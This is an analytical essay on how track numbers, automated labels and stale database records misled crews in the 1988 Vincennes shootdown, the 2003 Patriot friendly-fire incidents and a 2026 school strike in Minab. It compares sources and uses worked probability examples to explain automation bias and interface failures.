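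At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester sent out the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. Rogers identified the aircraft as an American A-6 attack jet and said that another ship, USS Spruance, had given it the number by coincidence. He recalled asking, as the airliner reached 20 miles, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed the number into a keypad and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

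The answer may have been true of the A-6, but Rogers was asking about the aircraft coming towards him. The operator could have avoided the mistake by rolling a cursor onto the approaching symbol and hooking it, which would have selected the airliner whatever its number.

### The comparison with a dangling pointer

Hew compares 4474 with a dangling pointer, a common software fault. A pointer is a stored memory address that a program uses to find data. Suppose a program keeps a customer's record at address 5000 and saves a pointer to it. If the program deletes that record and later puts a different customer's record at 5000, the old pointer is left dangling, and a program that follows it will read a complete, properly formed record about the wrong customer. Such faults are hard to detect because the program usually keeps calculating with the wrong data instead of crashing straight away.

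In this comparison, 4474 is the address and the captain's memory is the old note. Between 10:18 and 10:21, a query about 4474 would presumably have found nothing, and the operator would have known that something was wrong. After Manchester's message, the number was in use again, so the same query returned what looked like a valid answer, which hid the error.

Aegis also gave each track an internal storage number that operators never saw. According to Dotterway, the airliner's storage number stayed the same from detection to impact, so the computer had a stable way to refer to the aircraft. Operators had to use a different number, which could change without warning.

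The comparison is imperfect because an operator in the same room as the captain, unlike a program, might know what he meant. The details of a hooked track included its identity, bearing and range, so the readout for 4474 should have shown a friendly aircraft 110 miles away in the wrong direction. For the mistake to go uncorrected, someone had to report the altitude and speed without noticing any of this. That could happen during a gun battle, and it would be a good example of the brief lapses Hew has in mind, but it is a lot to assume about a person nobody has identified.

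### What the large screens left out

The senior officers faced four flat screens, each 42 inches square. The symbols on them could show identity, position, course and speed, and an operator could add a tag of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, for the track the operator had selected.

To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator therefore had to take at least two readings and remember the earlier one. The airliner climbed 1,130 feet in the last 43 seconds before it was hit. Two readings taken ten seconds apart would have differed by only about 260 feet, at an altitude of around 13,000 feet. Rogers did not take those readings himself, because his display was set to the gunboats and he relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

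The large screens also simplified the airway. It was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of Rogers's main air-defence adviser showed it as a single line, slightly west of the true centre. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, because the airliners he had seen before had kept close to it. Meanwhile, an operator had tagged the track "F-14" because of a single doubtful reply, and everyone could see the tag on the large screen but not the reply.

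Crowe accepted that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data was accurate, but after visiting a mock-up with the Secretary of Defense, he recommended more human engineering of the displays. His comments in the Department of Defense report asked for a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and for the vital items to go on the large screen so that officers would not have to keep switching between displays. He also wanted the Navy to examine marking tracks on that screen as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty recommended studying how to show altitude on the large screen and how to make the IFF range gate follow a hooked track. The incident also prompted years of research on decision aids for crews like that of the Vincennes.

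A marker reading "ascending" would have let anyone check the spoken reports at a glance, but it might still have gone unread. Crist pointed out that the air-defence adviser passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout directly in front of him, which showed the altitude increasing.

### The view from USS Sides

Sides was tracking the same aircraft with less advanced equipment, and its crew had heard Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14. The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, still judged it no threat. According to the Department of Defense timeline, his reasons were how close the aircraft's path would bring it to Sides, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and past experience. He noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two members of his crew had decided that the first aircraft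 was a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. They said they told the officer on watch, but he did not remember hearing it.

Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, goes further in *The Fog of War* and credits Carlson with recognising a civilian airliner. In Cox's account, Carlson had his missile radar illuminate the aircraft, expecting that a fighter pilot would react, and saw no reaction. He kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture.

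Carlson's judgement shows that the available data could support the right answer, but not that better displays alone would have produced it aboard Vincennes. Unlike Vincennes, Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. However, the crew of Sides also knew the aircraft by 4131, the number it kept, so they were much less likely to ask about the old number.

An officer aboard Vincennes also suspected an airliner. At about 10:21 he stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 tag stayed on the screen.

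### Testing the track-number account

Cox tells the story of 4474 as fact, but Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes Incident*, offer it as one possible explanation for the confusion over altitude. Rogers told Dotterway that it was only part of the answer. Some steps in the account rest on the ship's data, and others on what he remembered.

| Step | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 | Ship's data | Established |
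| Manchester used 4474 for a distant friendly aircraft | Ship's data | Established |
| At 10:22 one console selected 4474 for five seconds, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots | Ship's data | Established |
| That aircraft was an A-6, and it was descending | Rogers's account | Reported |
| Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending | Rogers's account | Reported; no recording exists |
| The console selected 4474 in order to answer him | Timing and similar figures | Inferred |
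| The answer led to the later reports of a descent | Comparison of memories with data | Inferred |

The five-second selection is the strongest evidence because it shows that somebody aboard looked up the wrong aircraft at about the right time. But the Department of Defense report contains no testimony from that console's operator about why he made the selection or what he said next. Fogarty found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 and concluded that no crossover of tracks had occurred, but this doesn't settle whether someone was still using 4474.

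Dotterway tried to fill the gap with statistics. She plotted 18 altitudes that crew members remembered and found only a weak downward trend. She then removed seven that roughly matched the airliner's recorded climb, and two more that seemed out of place. The remaining nine had a correlation of −0.84 with time, which she took as a sign of a second, descending aircraft. But removing the memories of a climb was bound to make the rest look more like a descent. The result also depends heavily on one operator's memory of 12,000 feet at 10:22, without which the correlation weakens to −0.46.

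The timing is a more serious problem. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system forty seconds after the console selected it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest. Fogarty found that Rogers received correct altitudes until about then. So when the false reports began in the final seconds, track 4474 was probably no longer in the system to look up.

An earlier mistake could still have suggested that the airliner was descending. The operator who remembered 12,000 feet placed it at a range of 25 miles, where the airliner was at 8,400 feet. If he had read the altitude of track 4474 instead, a correct reading of 9,200 feet shortly afterwards would have looked like a drop of 2,800 feet. This explanation is speculative, but it requires only one wrong reading.

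### Other explanations for the descent

Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator had called out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or had swapped the two figures himself. The coordinator's testimony fits this well. He remembered the altitude staying at 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, then being 10,000 feet at 10 miles. From 11 miles inwards, his altitudes in thousands of feet match the ranges in miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that results from mistaking miles for thousands of feet.

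This is probably the best explanation for the final reports, though it too relies on memory. It also supports Hew's broader argument about handovers better than his own example does. One person passed a number to others without anything to show what it measured, and the listeners assumed the wrong meaning.

It does not explain why several people remembered about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, about half a minute after the missile hit. Fogarty thought one supervisor was remembering this. Others may have picked up the figure from the ship's own report that evening, which gave 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The same report gave the airliner's IFF code as 6675, and more than one operator remembered 6675 although the recorded code was 6760. Agreement between these witnesses is therefore weak evidence that they saw the same thing on their screens.

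Two Navy medical specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, arrived after the hearings had closed and put more weight on stress and expectation. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The theory explains why the errors in the final minute made the aircraft look more dangerous. It does not explain the particular numbers, because it would fit almost any alarming mistake. It is compatible with a mix-up between range and altitude, since a crew expecting an attack had less reason to question a falling number.

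The crew was under a lot of stress. When one of the ship's guns jammed, Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Another operator pressed the button requesting radar guidance for the missiles more than twenty times, because the officer responsible had not completed the authorisation steps.

### Whether the errors changed the decision

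Crowe thought neither the false F-14 identification nor the false descent was decisive. He argued that the track would have remained "unknown, assumed enemy" without the Mode II reply, and that an attacker might well switch off its military transponder anyway. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He thought the real problems were the surface battle, the aircraft's direct approach from an airfield the military used, the unanswered radio warnings and the lack of time. He also defended Rogers's reliance on his subordinates.

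Crist approved the decision to fire but thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his command system.

Crowe's argument is weaker than it looks because he considers each error separately. Correcting the altitude alone might not have made an unidentified aircraft seem harmless, and an F-14 might have seemed threatening even while climbing. Together, though, the errors made the aircraft look to Rogers like a fighter diving at him. He already had permission to fire at 20 miles but had held back because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. This suggests he was still weighing the evidence, although the shrinking distance alone might have forced him to fire a minute later.

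Cox reports that some of Rogers's fellow officers thought the fatal choices came earlier, when his aggressive handling of the ship put him in that position. He had left his assigned station that morning to approach the gunboats, and a superior had ordered him back. When the gunboats fired near his helicopter, he turned back and followed them into Iranian waters, where he had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire on the airliner.

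## When the label is wrong: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator aboard the Vincennes wrongly tagged the airliner as an F-14 by hand. In Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, software assigns such labels automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews twice fired at tracks that the software had labelled as enemy missiles and hit allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first aircraft, a British Tornado, is the clearer case of a false label because its symbol marked a real object in the right place but gave the wrong type.

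### How Patriot labels a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot adopted Safeguard's logic but covers lower airspace, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile.

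In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. McCarthy (2013) adds in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the software has to recognise missiles that fly in very different ways because the Army deploys Patriot all over the world.

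The Ministry did not publish the criteria, but a hypothetical rule illustrates the problem. Suppose the software labels a track as an anti-radiation missile if it is descending towards the radar at more than 350 knots and has not answered IFF. An aircraft coming in to land at 360 knots with a dead transponder would get the same symbol as a missile diving at 1,500 knots, so the operator could not tell from the symbol that the aircraft had barely met the rule.

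### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 at about 18,000 feet, just after the aircraft began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on its return from a raid on Baghdad. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, Dave Rhys Williams, were killed. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that labelled the track as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, received no reply and fired. The software's criteria for that label already included a missing reply, so if the crew took the silence as confirmation, they counted the same evidence twice.

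Coalition aircraft used two relevant IFF modes, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation after that. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that might not show in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedures for a failed transponder. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. As McCarthy says, the battery was relying on a single source of identification, and that source failed. A power failure might have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 as well, but the inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

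Other units could have told the crew what the aircraft was, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had no view of the wider airspace. The Ministry of Defence thought that with a better view, the crew would probably have recognised that the aircraft was friendly and had a broken transponder. The poor connection may also explain why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes.

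The rules of engagement allowed a battery in this condition to fire in self-defence. The inquiry judged these rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but that training focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms.

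The crew had about one minute according to the inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. A minute might allow a radio call to the next battery, while ten seconds is barely enough to read the track's data. The longer figure has better support because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley gives his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. He may have been timing a shorter interval, such as the one between the label and the launch, but he does not say so.

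The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. But the crew had no sign that the label was likely to change, or that the aircraft had met the criteria only when it started to descend.

### The Navy jet near Karbala

Ten days later, on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. This time the false label on the aircraft was "tactical ballistic missile", which means a short-range ballistic missile.

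The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the battalion command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command post ordered a launch.

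Hawley describes the order differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. When the missile symbol appeared, the officer in charge at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. In Hew's terms, the officer's meaning was lost in down conversion, because the launcher setting had no option for "prepare, but wait".

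The sources also disagree about what the symbol represented. Central Command says the crews mistook the jet for a missile, and Hawley's 2007 report also says it was misclassified. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker had then found White's jet. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, suggests how both accounts could be partly true. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic trajectory, or "ghost track". The jet would then have helped to create the track without flying the path it showed. On that account, the software produced a false trajectory as well as a wrong label.

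This cannot be checked against recordings because, according to Riggs (2004) in *Blue On Blue*, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, cites unnamed Army sources who said the symbol came with a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on the battery itself and a sign that several batteries were tracking the missile. These details made the label look well supported, but the launch and impact points were calculated from the same doubtful track.

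The Army had some warning before the invasion. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to a later internal Army report, a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

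### Eleven engagements

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign. Hawley counts nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were against the wrong side. *Machine Failing* gives three out of 12 because it includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto his aircraft. That was also a case of mistaken identity, but Patriot did not fire, so two out of 11 better measures how often a Patriot launch was a mistake.

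Nine of the ten engagements under the ballistic missile label were against real missiles. The only engagement under the anti-radiation missile label was against the Tornado. One case is far too few to calculate an error rate, but success against ballistic missiles was no reason for crews to trust the anti-radiation missile label.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine enemy missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, the batteries had potentially millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once. The Board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

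### How much a missile label is worth

How often a label is right depends on how good the classifier is and how common the labelled thing is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one track in 200 is a missile. The classifier labels 95 per cent of missiles correctly and mislabels 2 per cent of aircraft as missiles.

Out of 20,000 tracks, 100 are missiles and 19,900 are aircraft. The classifier puts a missile label on 95 of the missiles and 398 of the aircraft. Only 95 of the 493 labels are right, or about 19 per cent. For any base rate b, the share of tracks that are missiles, the calculation is

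P(missile, given the label) = 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.02(1 − b)).

The table shows the result for the same classifier in different skies.

| Share of tracks that are missiles | Chance that a missile label is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 200 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 4,500 | 1% |

The last row is close to the ratio of enemy missiles to coalition flights in 2003. It shows why a classifier that is reliable during a heavy missile attack can be mostly wrong when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. It does not show that only 1 per cent of Patriot's real labels were right, because the error rates are invented and one flight is not the same as one track. The Defense Science Board said that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

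The symbol is the same in every row. If a crew has learned in simulated missile raids that the label is nearly always right, they will see no sign on the screen that this has changed.

Narrower criteria can make the label much more reliable. Suppose a stricter rule caught 90 per cent of missiles and mislabelled only 0.2 per cent of aircraft. If one in 200 tracked objects were a missile, the missile label would be right 69 per cent of the time, but the system would miss ten missiles in every hundred instead of five. The British inquiry wanted tighter criteria of this kind, based on the known threat from Iraq.

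A label that is probably wrong may still justify firing. If letting a missile through is k times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and firing would stop the missile, a crew should fire when the chance of a missile exceeds 1/(1 + k). If k is 5, the threshold is 17 per cent, so the crew should fire at 19 per cent and hold fire at 5 per cent, even though the symbol looks the same in both cases.

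Agreement between batteries is weaker evidence when they are likely to make the same mistakes. If a second classifier with the same error rates also reports a missile, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that the object is a missile rises from 19 to 92 per cent. If whatever misled the first classifier is certain to mislead the second, the chance stays at 19 per cent. The batteries near Karbala used the same kind of equipment to track the same object, and their radars may have been interfering with one another, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

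### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley thinks the two shootdowns had been almost inevitable for years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not teach operators about it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its users continued to believe that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Training emphasised what an Army inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

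Automation had changed the operators' job from controlling the system to supervising it. They had to watch for hours while nothing went wrong, then understand an unfamiliar situation and overrule the computer within seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley attributes the crews' trust in the label to automation bias, a tendency psychologists have also studied in the laboratory. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

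Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, Patriot crews again engaged friendly aircraft too often. By 2017 the Army was teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley said it had not made the training much longer. The US Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

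*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the label. It puts more blame on a development process in which soldiers tried the software only when it was too late to change the design.

The best evidence against this comes from Riggs. Another Patriot crew, about 100 miles south of the battery that shot down White, saw the symbol for the second jet in his flight change from unknown to ballistic missile. Despite orders to launch, the officers examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White displayed fifteen missile symbols at once, and its officers fired at none of them.

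These examples are less conclusive than they look. Riggs's sources are anonymous, and their claim that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile contradicts the British inquiry. The southern crew also had more time, and ignoring all fifteen symbols would have been disastrous if one had represented a real threat. Still, the crew's decision suggests that Patriot could give operators enough information to doubt a label when they had time to look for it.

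### Procedure, time and the display

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado has a strong case that it followed procedure. Central Command found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that a British coroner nevertheless called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the crew's training and the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path. These findings are compatible, because the two soldiers who had a minute to decide did not write the procedures, plan the training or choose the site.

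The defence is weaker for the Navy jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was based on hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

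In the Tornado case, the most useful addition to the display might have been a short list of reasons beside the symbol: descending towards the radar, no Mode 4 reply, Mode 1 codes not loaded. The last item would have shown the crew that the battery had never tried one of its two ways of recognising friendly aircraft. A warning that the track barely met the criteria would have given them a reason to spend part of the minute they had calling the neighbouring battery. Neither addition would have fixed the transponder or supplied the missing data link, and a crew trained to fire quickly might have ignored both.

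It is harder to say what would have saved White. Riggs's sources said that a tab called "track amplification data" would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone could check it. Displaying the speed next to the symbol would have made it visible without opening the tab. If the track was a ghost with a false ballistic path, though, its speed might have looked like a missile's too. If Hawley is right about the order, a simpler warning could have prevented the launch even if no one had identified the track. It would have shown the officer at the command post that the batteries were in automatic mode and that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

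## When the label is out of date: the Minab school strike of 2026

The Patriot software gave the Tornado the wrong label from the start, but a label can also become wrong later because the object changes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military, and the US target database still labelled it that way.

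Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same totals, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while a separate UN letter cited at least 168 deaths. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), US senators gave a total of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. Some reports use 168 for the children and others for everyone killed, which may explain part of the gap. The Airwars count has the best support because Airwars named each person it counted, though it could omit people nobody has identified.

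The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the database record comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters. The satellite images of the school are better evidence because anyone can buy and check them.

### How a place keeps an old label

An aircraft's track disappears soon after detections stop, but a building's record stays in a database until somebody changes it. Because the building doesn't move, its symbol remains in the right place however old the label is.

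The main US store of such records is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times in June 2026, describes its role. Pentagon doctrine treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so the same database could be used to mark a building for attack or to protect it. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs".

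The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which will automate more of the updating. The replacement is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, but authoritative targeting data still relies on MIDB.

Analysts update these records slowly. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on places in Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update several thousand targets there. If "several thousand" means 3,000, they updated fewer than 60 a week, and at that rate 1,000 targets would take about four months.

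Analysts therefore have to choose which records to refresh first. Before the war with Iran, they began with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites until later, according to Aydogan (2026), who summarised a CNN investigation for the Anadolu news agency. This order makes sense for hitting targets, because a missile launcher can drive away in an hour, but less sense for protecting civilians. A missile aimed at a launcher's old position will often land in an empty field, but civilians may have moved into a building since its record was last updated, and a strike based on that record can hit them.

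Old labels are usually right, which makes the wrong ones hard to notice. Suppose a share h of sites changes use each year and nobody updates the records. After t years, the chance that a label is still correct is

P(still correct) = (1 − h)^t.

If one site in 500 changes each year (an invented rate), 98 per cent of ten-year-old labels are still correct. A planner who spot-checks ten of them has an 82 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. But a list of 1,000 such labels will contain about 20 wrong ones.

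### Maven, one screen for many sources

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to search drone footage by computer. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" and now have one. In Maven, they can pick a target on a map and receive a proposed unit, weapon and line of attack.

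The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September, says Maven combines more than 150 inputs. Large language models summarise documents for its users, and the system can suggest and rank targets. The Pentagon says people make the decision to strike.

Maven takes its labels from other sources, so if MIDB lists a school as a naval facility, Maven's users will see it labeled that way. Combining sources can expose conflicts between them, but it can also hide differences in their age, because a drone image from this morning and a ten-year-old label may appear on the same map. Planners used to assemble this picture by opening several systems, which was slow but reminded them that the information came from different places.

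### The building and its record

The table shows the history of the site alongside the history of its record. The images from 2013 and 2016 come from Straight Arrow News, and most of the rest from the two Bloomberg reports.

| Date | The site | The record |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is inside the base compound | Part of a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| 2016 | A fence separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance | No change |
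| 2017–2018 | Walls and entrances are complete; there are painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | No change |
| 2019 | The school is open | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool; the target database stays the same |
| After 2019 | The school has a public presence online | Reviewers look at the building several more times without updating the database |
| February 2026 | Children are at morning lessons when the missiles hit | Central Command uses the old data to set coordinates, and Maven recommends the site for the first day |

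The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. Those images would date from about 2019, when the fence had been up for roughly three years and the pitch was already there. If they showed the site clearly, their age alone does not explain the mistake. The label was older than the images, and apparently nobody checked it against them.

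Parts of a record can therefore date from different years. Someone might have assigned a building's label in 2012, added the newest image in 2019 and signed off the last review in 2023 (these dates are invented). If a display put the review date in the symbol's date-time field, the record would look three years old in 2026, even though nobody had reconsidered what the building was for in fourteen years.

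Reporters have described three failures in handling this record: no one updated the label to reflect an analyst's evidence, commanders overrode a warning about old data, and some staff counted on an automatic check that Maven did not provide. A better interface could have corrected the mistaken belief about Maven more easily than the other two failures.

### The remark that never reached the database

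The analyst who noticed the changes was studying possible future targets in Iran. The remark went into a digital tool for intelligence comments that was not connected to MIDB, and it never reached a commander. Bloomberg reported in June, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that at least two tools for commenting on imagery have historically not been connected to the target database. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst recognised the building as a probable school and told one other person.

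Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such doubts. In his letter (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), he said that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Repeated reviews add little if each reviewer starts from the same record, just as the agreement between the Patriot batteries near Karbala added little.

A planner's screen would have given no sign that a remark was missing, and redesigning the screen could not have supplied it. The Pentagon first had to connect the two systems. An interface could then have displayed the remark beside the label, and a planner who read it could have asked for a new image.

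A connection might still not have been enough, because a remark is one person's doubt and someone with the authority to change the label has to act on it. The later reviewers changed nothing, although they may never have seen what the analyst wrote. An interface could help by keeping a doubt attached to the target until a named person accepts or rejects it.

### The warning that commanders set aside

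CNN reported in July that alerts in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets had marked records that needed to be verified again. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. One source told CNN that "it was obviously old info," according to Aydogan's summary.

In CNN's follow-up nine days later, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen repeats the main finding that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

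This account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. According to The New Indian Express, which summarised the September investigation, confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. People who had seen a warning should have been less sure. Perhaps the commanders who saw the alerts did not review this site. Or perhaps everyone treated the alert as a paperwork matter, since it showed only that the data was old, not that the building had changed. Both reports rely on anonymous officials, and only the Pentagon's findings could settle the question.

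An alert about a record's age is also less useful when most records have one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry the alert and 12 of those have the wrong label. A commander who overrides an alert will be right 98 per cent of the time and may learn to ignore it. If an analyst needs half an hour to check a record, checking all 600 takes 300 hours, or ten hours for a team of thirty. With these invented numbers, a delay of less than a day would have caught all 12 errors. But a commander under orders to strike at once would have seen a long queue of warnings, nearly all of them about correctly labelled targets.

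An interface could make the queue shorter and more useful. Software could move a record to the top if recent images show a new wall or a public map shows a school at those coordinates. It could also keep the alert visible at every later stage and record who dismissed it and why. A commander who saw the warning could still decide to go ahead.

US doctrine already includes an optional, slower check called target vetting, in which officials consider new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but the school's label did not change.

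### The check that staff expected from Maven

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Bloomberg, in its September report for the Los Angeles Times, could not establish why. They may have done so because Maven drew on so many sources. If one of those sources contained warnings about old information, a user could reasonably have assumed that Maven would repeat them.

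Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts don't describe. So Palantir may be right about its obligations even if some users misunderstood the product.

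The military had other ways to catch the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a last review by people in the day or two before a strike. If reviewers noticed something odd, they commonly had image-analysis software compare satellite pictures taken at different times. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. The procedure is weak because the software looks for changes only after a person suspects one.

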